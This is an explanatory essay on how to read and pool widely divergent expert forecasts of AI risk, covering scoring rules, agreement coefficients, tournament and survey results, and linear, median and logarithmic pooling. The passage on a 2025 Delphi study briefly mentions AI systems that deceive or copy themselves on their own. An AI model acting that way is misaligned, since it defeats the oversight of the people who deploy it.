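# How to combine expert forecasts of AI risk when the experts barely agree

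## What it means for forecasts to agree

Forecasts of AI risk are probabilities that people attach to harmful outcomes of artificial intelligence, including human extinction. The worst outcomes have no past cases to count, so researchers ask people who know the subject or who have forecast accurately on other subjects, and the answers can be very far apart. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a study with 22 people who disagreed about the danger and who all worked through the same material. According to the study's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) at 20%, and the sceptical ones put it at 0.12%.

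A reader can respond to such numbers in three ways. The first is to pool them into a single probability by a fixed rule, such as an average. The second is to give more weight to people whose earlier forecasts were more accurate. The third is to report a range instead of a single probability. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, leans toward reporting a range because it considers ignorance, rather than randomness, the main form of uncertainty in AI risk.

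How to respond to disagreement among forecasters depends partly on what kind of disagreement it is. "The experts barely agree" can describe several different situations, and telling them apart takes a little arithmetic.

### Probabilities, odds and scores

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p). A 20% forecast is odds of 1 to 4, and a 0.12% forecast is odds of about 1 to 832. For rare events, the odds and the probability are almost equal.

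Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the same 100 events, of which 10 happen. Ana gives every event 10%. Ben gives 50% to 20 of the events and 0% to the other 80, and all 10 that happen are among his 20. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often the events happen. A tenth of Ana's 10% events happen, as do half of Ben's 50% events and none of his 0% events. Ben is still the better forecaster, and he does better on both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, where lower is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Ana averages 0.09 and Ben 0.05. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Ana averages 0.33 and Ben 0.14.

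Ana and Ben disagreed about every event, though both were calibrated. They disagreed because Ben had information that let him sort the events. So disagreement alone does not prove that anybody is bad at stating probabilities.

Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. If Ana believes q and reports p, her expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. The logarithmic score has the same property, but the two scores differ greatly at small probabilities. Suppose Ana believes 1% and reports 0.01%. This adds only 0.0001 to her expected Brier score, the same as if she had believed 51% and reported 50%. Her expected logarithmic score worsens by 0.036 in the first case and 0.0002 in the second.

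Whether forecasts agree depends partly on the scale used to compare them. In percentage points, 0.01% and 1% are about one point apart, and so are 50% and 51%. In odds, 0.01% and 1% differ by a factor of about a hundred, roughly the same factor as between 1% and 50%, while 50% and 51% differ by only 4%. If forecasts of extinction are plotted on an axis from 0 to 100%, most of the low ones merge at the bottom, and a reader may conclude that those forecasters agree. Plotting the odds on a logarithmic axis shows that they can differ as much as anyone else. However, a logarithmic axis can't show a forecast of exactly 0%.

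The limits of the percentage scale also affect comparisons between questions. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated how much an AI model would help attackers with ransomware. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied far more than their estimates of probabilities. Some of that difference may be real, but comparing the raw variances is a poor way to tell which question divides the experts more, because a probability must lie between 0 and 1 while the number of attackers has no upper limit.

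### Ranges that do not overlap, and estimates that differ by large ratios

Forecasters often give a range as well as a best estimate. If Ana says 10%, with a range from 5% to 40%, and Ben says 0.1%, with a range from 0.02% to 0.5%, then each considers the other's whole range implausible. This is a strong form of near-zero agreement, because each thinks the other is wrong and neither considers the question open.

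Forecasts can be compatible even when the ratio between their best estimates is large. Ana could estimate 10%, with a range from 0.1% to 60%, and Ben 0.5%, with a range from 0.01% to 15%. Their best estimates differ twentyfold, but their ranges mostly overlap, so each regards the other's figure as quite possible. Close best estimates can also have ranges that don't overlap, such as 10% (9% to 11%) and 13% (12% to 14%), though hardly any decision would depend on the difference.

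An expert who takes colleagues seriously but still gives an estimate far from theirs should normally state a wide range, so a narrow one ought to raise a question about that expert. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* used this idea as a check, comparing the width of each expert's range with that expert's distance from the group's combined view. The check tests whether experts' confidence fits their position in the group. It can't show whether the group is right, and the paper concedes that all the experts might be far from the truth.

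### An agreement coefficient near zero

Some studies report a single coefficient of agreement, and a value near zero sounds damning. A widely used one is the intraclass correlation. In its simplest version, which *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* sets out, each rating is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item under rating, and an error that covers everything else. For experts who rate risks, the coefficient for a single rater is then

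ICC = variance between questions / (variance between questions + error variance).

The denominator is the total variance, so the coefficient falls when the experts scatter more, as a measure of agreement should. It also falls when the risks are similar to each other, and readers misinterpret this case. In the example below, four invented experts rate the severity of four risks from 1 to 5.

| Risk | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Mean |
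|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.50 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.50 |

No two raters differ by more than one point on any risk, and everyone thinks all four risks are serious. The error variance, calculated from the scatter within the rows, is 0.229. With that much scatter, the means of four ratings would have a variance of 0.229/4 = 0.057 even if the four risks were identical. The means in the table also have a variance of 0.057, so the estimate attributes none of that variance to real differences between the risks, and the estimated coefficient is exactly zero.

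If all four experts rated risk A at 1 instead of 4, they would disagree just as much as before, but the coefficient would jump to 0.93.

*Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior* is a real study that happened to produce the same figure. Nine experts rated 60 pieces of advice, 20 from each of three sources, and the coefficient for the overall quality score was 0.93. It was lower within each source, where the answers were more alike, even though the same nine experts rated all of them.

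Other coefficients have the same weakness. Cohen's kappa compares the observed rate of agreement with the rate that chance would produce, κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e). When nearly all the ratings fall in one category, chance alone produces a great deal of agreement, so kappa can be low even if the raters usually agree. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal summaries, reports a kappa of −0.11 on one item where the annotators gave identical ratings 78.6% of the time and were never more than a point apart. In the plain formula, chance agreement of about 81% gives that result. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking*, which also got negative coefficients, warns against reading them as agreement worse than chance, because when raters put almost everything at the top of the scale, too little variance is left to detect anything.

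It helps to distinguish agreement from reliability, as *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* does. Agreement is how close the scores are to each other, and reliability is how well they distinguish the items being rated. The intraclass correlation measures reliability, and it can fall to zero when the ratings span a narrow range, even if agreement is high.

One can also test directly how close the answers are. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, showing them each other's answers between rounds. For ratings of who is vulnerable to a risk and who is responsible for it, they declared consensus when at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were on it. This rule doesn't depend on whether the risks differ, but it favors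 items rated at the end of the scale, because answers can stray only downwards from 5 but in both directions from 3. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability items with a median of 5 and on only 14% of those rated "moderately vulnerable", the middle of the scale. Experts may well agree more about the clear cases, but part of the gap could come from the scale.

### The same ranking with different numbers

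The opposite case matters more for AI risk. Two invented experts give the probability that each of four risks causes a catastrophe:

| Risk | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.4% |
| B | 20% | 0.2% |
| C | 10% | 0.1% |
| D | 5% | 0.05% |

Ana and Ben rank four risks in the same order, and both think each risk is twice as likely as the next. But Ana's probabilities are a hundred times Ben's, so even her lowest is more than ten times his highest. They would agree on which risk to work on first, but not on how much to spend on all four together.

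The intraclass correlation for this table depends on which form is used. Calculated on the logarithms of the probabilities, the one-way form defined above is −0.74, because it counts the constant gap between Ana and Ben as error. A form that measures only consistency removes any constant gap between raters first, and gives a perfect 1. Shrout and Fleiss's *Intraclass correlations* (1979) offered guidelines for choosing among six forms. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten and ask researchers to say which they used. Readers can learn almost nothing from a coefficient for a table like this one unless the study names the form.

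The coefficient also depends on whether it describes a single rater or the average of several. If the single-rater coefficient is r, the coefficient for the mean of k raters is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). For a panel of 100 experts, a single-rater value of 0.05 gives a value of 0.84 for the average. One expert's rating is then a poor guide to another's, even though a second panel of 100 similar people would produce much the same averages.

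Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, five times at each reasoning setting. The coefficient was 0.54 for one run and 0.85 for the mean of five, as the formula predicts. The "raters" are repeated runs, and the "items" are the models at each setting. So 0.54 means that about half of the variance lay between models and settings, and the rest came from models giving different answers when asked the same question again. The coefficient does not measure whether the models agree with one another, though it is easy to misread it that way.

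The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among AI researchers. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and Kauk thinks it unlikely that the models are making independent judgments. Forecasters who draw on the same sources will agree whether or not the sources are right, so the models' agreement isn't a sign that 10% is about right.

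### Splitting the spread into doubt and disagreement

When forecasters state their own uncertainty, an identity separates it from the disagreement between them. Imagine picking one forecaster at random and then drawing a value from that person's distribution. The variance of the result is

total variance = average within-forecaster variance + variance of the forecasters' means.

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, predict the percentage of work hours that AI will assist in some future year. Ana's distribution has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and Ben's has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 15. Their variances are 25 and 225, which average 125. Their means each lie 10 from the midpoint of 20, so the variance of the means is 100. The total variance is 225, of which 56% comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty and 44% from disagreement between them.

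Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, applied this to a panel of 339 experts. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, within-forecaster uncertainty made up 53% of the variance and disagreement 47%. Across all the questions where experts could express uncertainty, the shares were 49% and 51%, respectively. The calculation requires fitting a full curve to the few percentiles that each expert supplied, so the exact shares depend on assumptions about the tails. Still, on questions like these, a typical expert's own uncertainty is roughly as large as the disagreement between experts, so the experts are much less divided than two camps whose ranges don't overlap.

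That comfort does not extend to forecasts of catastrophe. For a yes-or-no event, a forecaster who gives a probability p has a within-forecaster variance of p(1 − p), because the outcome itself is uncertain. For forecasts of 20% and 0.12%, the average within-forecaster variance is 0.0806 and the variance of the two means is 0.0099, so disagreement accounts for only 11% of the total. By this measure the two forecasters mostly agree, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 167. This happens because variance depends on the squared difference between the probabilities, which is always small when both are small. For rare events, the ratio of the odds, here about 208, is more informative.

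## How far apart experts' AI forecasts are

Forecasts of human extinction from AI differ by large ratios even when everyone answers the same question in the same few months. The clearest case is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were almost certainly 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts. The superforecasters had been accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, while the experts knew a relevant subject such as AI or nuclear weapons. Some published accounts give 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the question on AI extinction by 2100, along with only 29 AI experts.

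Participants went through four stages, revising their forecasts in teams and writing out their reasons, and the institute gave prizes for good ones. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so for such questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. The medians came out as follows, where a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity:

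| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

The ratio between the groups' forecasts was largest for the near future, but the gap in percentage points was larger for later dates. For extinction, the gap grew from 0.02 points for 2030 to 2.6 points for 2100. The ratio still matters for 2030, even though both probabilities are small. With eight billion people alive, a 0.0001% chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, and a 0.02% chance means 1.6 million.

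Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives a rough idea of how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to kill everyone. The results are close, at about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts. The groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people in the first place.

### The spread inside each group

Individual forecasts differ much more than these medians do. Half of the superforecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% or less, but their answers are spread widely on a logarithmic scale. The highest probability any superforecaster gave was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. That ratio exaggerates the disagreement, because it depends on the two most extreme people and hardly anyone can have a considered reason for choosing one in a trillion over one in a billion. But even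 in the middle of the group, forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Two of the 29 AI experts gave forecasts orders of magnitude away from the rest. The other 27 were spread roughly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between one in a thousand and near certainty. A perfectly even spread would have a median of 3.2%, close to the actual median of 3%. A quarter of the forecasts would be below 0.6% and a quarter above 18%, and the odds at those two points differ by a factor of about 38. Two forecasts picked at random from such a spread would differ by more than a factor of eight about half the time. So knowing that a forecaster is an AI expert helps fairly little in predicting their forecast.

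The AI experts disagreed even more over shorter horizons, and their forecasts of extinction by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. The 15 participants who specialized in existential risk in general agreed the most of any group about extinction from AI by 2100, with forecasts that varied by one or two orders of magnitude, but they too were badly split about 2030. Their closer agreement about 2100 may be a result of selection, since most people who make a career of existential risk have first decided that it is substantial.

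Some of this disagreement has nothing to do with AI. The superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk from nuclear war and from natural causes also differed by orders of magnitude, though somewhat less than their estimates for AI. The 14 nuclear experts' forecasts were, if anything, slightly more spread out for nuclear extinction than for AI extinction. When an event is very unlikely, people can choose among probabilities such as 0.1%, 0.001% and 0.00001%, which they have little practice telling apart.

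The two groups agreed much more about priorities. Before and after the tournament, the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on catastrophic risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that the superforecasters put nuclear risk first when they divided the $50 billion after the tournament. The superforecasters usually favored AI even though they gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4% chance, almost twice the chance they gave an AI one. One explanation is that they thought AI risk was underfunded relative to its size.

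The experts weren't a random sample of people who know about AI or other threats. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement, so the gap between the two groups' forecasts could come partly from what the experts believed before they became experts.

### What larger surveys of AI researchers add

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed far more AI researchers than took part in the tournament, though without debate or rewards for accuracy. Its October 2023 survey reached 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their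 median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The question had no deadline and counted disempowerment as well as extinction, so the 5% isn't directly comparable with the tournament's 3%.

The gap between the mean and the median shows how unequal the answers were. The lower half of the answers can't average more than 5%, so the upper half must average at least 27.4%. Depending on how the survey phrased the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

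Many researchers, however, saw both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes as possible. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists (about a third of all respondents) still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The usual objection to the survey is its low response rate. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary by the survey's lead author, pointed out that only 15% of the people contacted had replied. Researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the invitation, which would raise the median risk estimate. This matters less for the finding that researchers disagree, because a sample missing many unworried people would probably understate the spread.

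The survey's results also go out of date quickly. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In the 2022 survey, fourteen months earlier, that date was 2060. A reader who compares forecasts from different years may therefore mistake a change over time for a disagreement. AI Impacts also noted that individuals in the 2023 survey "disagreed a lot" about the timing of human-level AI. It ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 its *FAQ* described those results as "coming soon". In November 2026, Kauk was still using the 2023 answers as the benchmark for what AI researchers think.

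Other recent surveys measure attitudes instead of probabilities. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) and believe theirs is the largest such survey. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of those researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks. They answered in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models appeared. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

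Neither result can be converted into a probability of catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could want a slowdown because the stakes are so high, and someone who puts it at 20% could oppose one because they think a less careful rival would carry on. The two results are also consistent with each other, because a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want it to arrive more slowly.

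The numbers that individual researchers announce publicly are even harder to compare. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) recounts several from the autumn of 2026. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no time limit in the statement Klainerman cites. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because each forecast has its own deadline and conditions, the three numbers don't show how much the researchers agree. People who volunteer a number to the press are also probably more worried than their colleagues.

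A self-selected audience can give very different answers from a survey sample. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered nearly the same question as the AI Impacts respondents. The audience's median answer was in the 40–60% band and its mean was 50.5%, while the median among the AI Impacts researchers was 5%. The event's organizers attributed the difference to who came, changes in the wording and answer format, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. The odds at the midpoint of that band are 19 times the odds at 5%, a bigger gap than the factor of eight between the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts on extinction by 2100.

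### Harm in the next few years

The forecasts above concern extreme and mostly distant outcomes. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about a nearer date, 2030, and a lower threshold of harm. In this Delphi study, the experts answered anonymously and could revise their answers between rounds. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025. For each of 24 risks they considered themselves qualified to judge, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or lasting, civilization-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy.

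The experts' mean estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm from "dangerous capabilities" was 21.5% if governments and companies took no new measures, and 12% if they made pragmatic and cost-effective efforts. This category covers AI systems that can deceive, design weapons, attack computers or copy themselves, whether people misuse them or they act on their own. Without new measures, the mean estimate was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

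The 95% confidence interval around the 21.5% average runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. This shows how precisely the study measured the average, not the range in which most experts' answers fell. An interval of that width implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. Multiplying that by the square root of the number of experts gives the standard deviation of their individual answers. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, so the standard deviation was somewhere between 14 and 31 points. Even 14 points is large next to a mean of 21.5, so many answers must have been far below the average and some far above it.

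Saeri and colleagues designed their consensus rule for single ratings on a five-point scale and so did not apply it to these probabilities. This means they did not formally test whether the experts agreed about catastrophe. The typical expert's expected level of harm was close to "substantial", the middle of the scale, but the experts differed sharply on how much probability to give the catastrophic end. They disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power than about risks with past cases to study, such as cybercrime.

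The experts also disagreed about which risks to worry about most. Each named three of the 24 risks as top concerns. Only 26.8% of experts named the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had chosen at random. The five risks with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means little.

The panel agreed most about who is responsible for dealing with the risks. For nearly all the risks, the median expert rated developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible, and most of these ratings met the consensus rule. The experts disagreed more about whether other groups were "moderately" responsible. Saeri and colleagues think these disagreements are largely about values, such as how much blame a distant supplier deserves, and that more data would not settle them. Disagreements about who is vulnerable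 are more about facts.

Another panel's forecasts suggest that 21.5% is high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians puts the chance of such an event by 2031 at roughly 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

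The Delphi panel's figure is higher than these, even though it covers only one category of risk over a slightly shorter period and requires a million deaths rather than the other question's 50. This is partly because the Delphi study reported means, which a few very high answers can raise, and also counted intangible harm. The study says that experts who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be unusually concerned about it, and that its panel had no track record in forecasting. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but they were considering events that would kill about 800 million people.

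### Capabilities, adoption and timelines

The 62% and 70% figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Most of the questions are about what AI will be able to do and how people will use it.

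As groups, experts and superforecasters give very similar forecasts of whether and when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey that asked for the chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms a highly skilled professional at almost all non-physical work, at a cost no more than five times a human's. The median answer was 80% in both groups. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

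The same survey asked about AI's importance in 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave level 8 a 35% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, while superforecasters gave 34% and 8.5%. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average level had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between the groups by about half.

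Groups with similar medians can still contain people who disagree. Disagreement between individuals made up about half of the variation that Murphy and colleagues found in the panel's forecasts. A quarter of the experts predicted that drugs discovered with AI would account for more than half of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter predicted less than 10%. Profession explained little of the disagreement. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers on average, and the differences between them were rarely statistically significant.

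Leaders of the top AI companies had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but most of the panel's experts rejected such early dates. Because these leaders are among the best-known voices in AI, a reader who follows the news could easily think that experts agree with them.

The panel also split on a question about mathematics. The experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems of which mathematicians had solved only one. The median was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. The odds at those two quartiles differ by a factor of ten.

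LEAP also asked experts how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median forecast was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Both figures are below the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, though the two panels had different members.

### Which questions divide experts

None of these studies published an agreement coefficient near zero for AI risk. The claim that experts barely agree is based on group medians and the spread of individual forecasts, and this evidence supports the claim much more for some questions than for others.

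Experts disagree most about the probability of extinction or of a very large catastrophe. Superforecasters' and AI experts' medians for extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of eight in odds, and forecasts within each group differed by far more. The ratios were larger for shorter horizons. The AI Impacts survey had over a thousand answers to its extinction question, and the mean was still more than three times the median, so more respondents would not have fixed the disagreement. The Delphi study used a lower threshold for catastrophe, and its experts still did not agree.

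Experts can also split into two camps, with hardly anyone in between. In a survey of 350 experts by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), about 46% expected that only a few actors would be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54% expected that dozens of states and other groups would. CFR attributes the split to two incompatible views of the technology. One is that better AI will keep requiring more data and computing power, so few can afford it, and the other is that breakthroughs will make it cheap. An average of the two forecasts would describe a future that almost none of the experts expect. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities, describes the field as also divided on whether AI could speed up its own development, when that might happen and what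 the risks would be.

Questions about AI's progress and use fall in between. Individual experts can be far apart on them, as they were on the Millennium Prize question, but experts and superforecasters differ little as groups. For a harmful event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion, the odds at the two medians differ by a factor of only 1.4, with the superforecasters' median being higher. Experts agree most on questions that don't require estimating a small probability, such as who should deal with the risks and whether AI deserves a large share of any extra effort.

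## The case for pooling, and how the choice of rule changes the answer

The most common response to a spread of forecasts is to pool them into one number. The case for pooling is strongest when a reader has no good reason to trust one forecaster more than another. The common pooling rules give similar results when forecasters roughly agree, but their results can differ by a factor of six or seven when forecasts are as far apart as those for AI extinction.

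### What averaging guarantees

People make different mistakes. One forecaster may overestimate how fast AI will improve, while another overestimates how well governments will respond. If such errors are independent they partly cancel, and the mean of 100 forecasts has only a hundredth of the error variance of a typical one. But forecasters who read the same papers and argue with the same people probably share many of their errors. If each error has variance σ² and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error variance of the mean of n forecasts is

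σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, the mean of 100 forecasts has 50.5% of the error variance of a single forecast, which is slightly worse than the mean of two forecasts with independent errors. Averaging also does not reduce a bias that all the forecasters share.

Another argument for averaging doesn't need independence at all. For any set of forecasts and any outcome,

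squared error of the mean = average squared error − variance of the forecasts.

This follows from writing each forecast as the mean plus a deviation. The deviations add up to zero, so the cross terms vanish when you square the errors and average them. This leaves the squared error of the mean plus the average squared deviation, which is the variance of the forecasts.

In the earlier example, Ana gave 10% to each of 100 events. Ben gave 50% to 20 of them, including all 10 that happened, and 0% to the rest. Their Brier scores averaged 0.07. The mean of their forecasts is 30% for Ben's 20 events and 5% for the other 80. The variance of their forecasts is 0.04 on the first group and 0.0025 on the second, or 0.01 on average across all 100 events. Subtracting that from 0.07 gives 0.06, which matches the Brier score calculated directly from the mean forecasts.

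The identity for squared error has been known since at least 1983. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, extends it to a large family of scores, some of which apply to whole distributions instead of single probabilities. For all of them, the gain from averaging equals a measure of the forecasters' disagreement and is the same whatever happens. With forecasts of 20% and 0.12%, the mean forecast's Brier score is 0.0099 lower than the forecasters' average score. It is 0.809 instead of 0.819 if the catastrophe happens, and 0.010 instead of 0.020 if it doesn't.

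This guarantee covers only the average member of the group. The mean can still lose to the best member, as it did to Ben. On a single yes-or-no event, it always loses to somebody unless everyone agrees, because some forecast must be closer to the truth than the mean is. Over more than one event, the mean can beat everyone. If two events both happen, and Ana gave them 90% and 30% while Ben gave them 30% and 90%, each scores 0.25, while their mean forecast of 60% for both events scores 0.16.

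The mean can also be very inaccurate. If everybody gives 1% to an event that then happens, the variance is zero and averaging doesn't reduce the error. Nor does disagreement by itself make the mean more accurate, because adding a wild forecaster to a panel usually raises the average error by more than it raises the variance.

Averages have done well on questions with known answers. *Combining forecasts* (1989), a review of the literature, concluded that combining forecasts can improve accuracy substantially and that simple methods often work about as well as complex ones. Medians also improved accuracy on the short-run questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Krüger proves that equal weights are the best fixed weights if all the forecasters have the same expected score and every pair has the same expected disagreement. A reader who can tell which forecasters are more accurate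 could give those forecasters more weight.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have reached a similar idea by asking how you should react when someone whose judgment is as good as yours disagrees with you. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal-weight view. He defines an epistemic peer as someone you think is as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagree. He argues that once you do disagree, you should still consider your peer as likely as you to be right, and not favor your own conclusion because it is yours.

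Elga's main argument imagines two friends who watch a long series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. Suppose one of them is 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After enough disagreements, she would be almost sure that she has the better record, even though nobody ever told her any of the results, which he considers absurd.

The same argument counts against the view that whoever assessed the evidence correctly may stick to their conclusion. Even if one friend is the better judge, she can't learn this by comparing her verdicts with the other's.

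A reader of AI forecasts is usually outside the dispute, which makes it easier to treat the two sides alike. If she thinks 20% and 0.12% are equally likely to be the right response to the evidence, her own probability should be their arithmetic mean, 10.1%.

Elga does not think his view always calls for simple averaging, because what you know about the circumstances of a disagreement also matters. In an example he takes from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends divide a modest restaurant bill, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. The first friend can reasonably trust her own answer, because before they disagreed she would have expected any answer that looked insane to her to be wrong. A sceptic about AI risk might reject a forecast of 20% for the same reason. But many worried people find 0.12% just as absurd. Elga notes that the case becomes symmetrical again if each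 side finds the other's answer insane and past disputes of that kind have gone either way about equally often.

One objection to the equal-weight view is that it would make people give up nearly all their opinions on controversial subjects, since capable people disagree about almost everything. Elga denies that it has this consequence. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, raises a different objection, that a person who holds the view must lower her confidence in it when she meets a peer who rejects it. This may be a serious problem for a general theory of disagreement, but it doesn't affect the error identity, which is a theorem.

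### Three rules and their answers

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities. The median is the middle forecast, or the midpoint of the middle two. For a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric mean of the odds, converted back into a probability. With equal weights, you multiply the n forecasters' odds together, take the nth root to get the pooled odds o, and calculate o/(1 + o).

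Probabilities of 20% and 0.12% are odds of 0.25 and 0.0012. The square root of their product is 0.0173, which converts back to a probability of 1.7%. The table below compares the rules on that pair and on an invented panel of five.

| Forecasts | Linear pool | Median | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12%, 20% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.01%, 0.5%, 2%, 10%, 40% | 10.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 0.0001%, 0.5%, 2%, 10%, 40% | 10.5% | 2% | 0.6% |
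| 0.01%, 0.5%, 2%, 10%, 80% | 18.5% | 2% | 2.1% |

The linear pool depends mostly on the highest forecasts. In the original panel, the person who says 40% contributes 8 of the 10.5 percentage points, and the pool hardly changes if the lowest forecast falls from one in ten thousand to one in a million. The same change lowers the logarithmic pool by a factor of 2.5. If anyone says exactly 0%, the logarithmic pool is zero, whatever the others say.

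This is a weakness for extreme risks. A logarithmic pool of the superforecasters' answers on AI extinction, for example, would depend heavily on how many zeros a few people put after the decimal point. The median avoids this problem, but it ignores how far the other forecasts are from the middle.

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) matches each proper scoring rule with a rule for pooling forecasts. It matches the Brier score with the linear pool and the logarithmic score with the logarithmic pool. It also proves that the matching pool has the best worst-case gain over the forecasters' average score.

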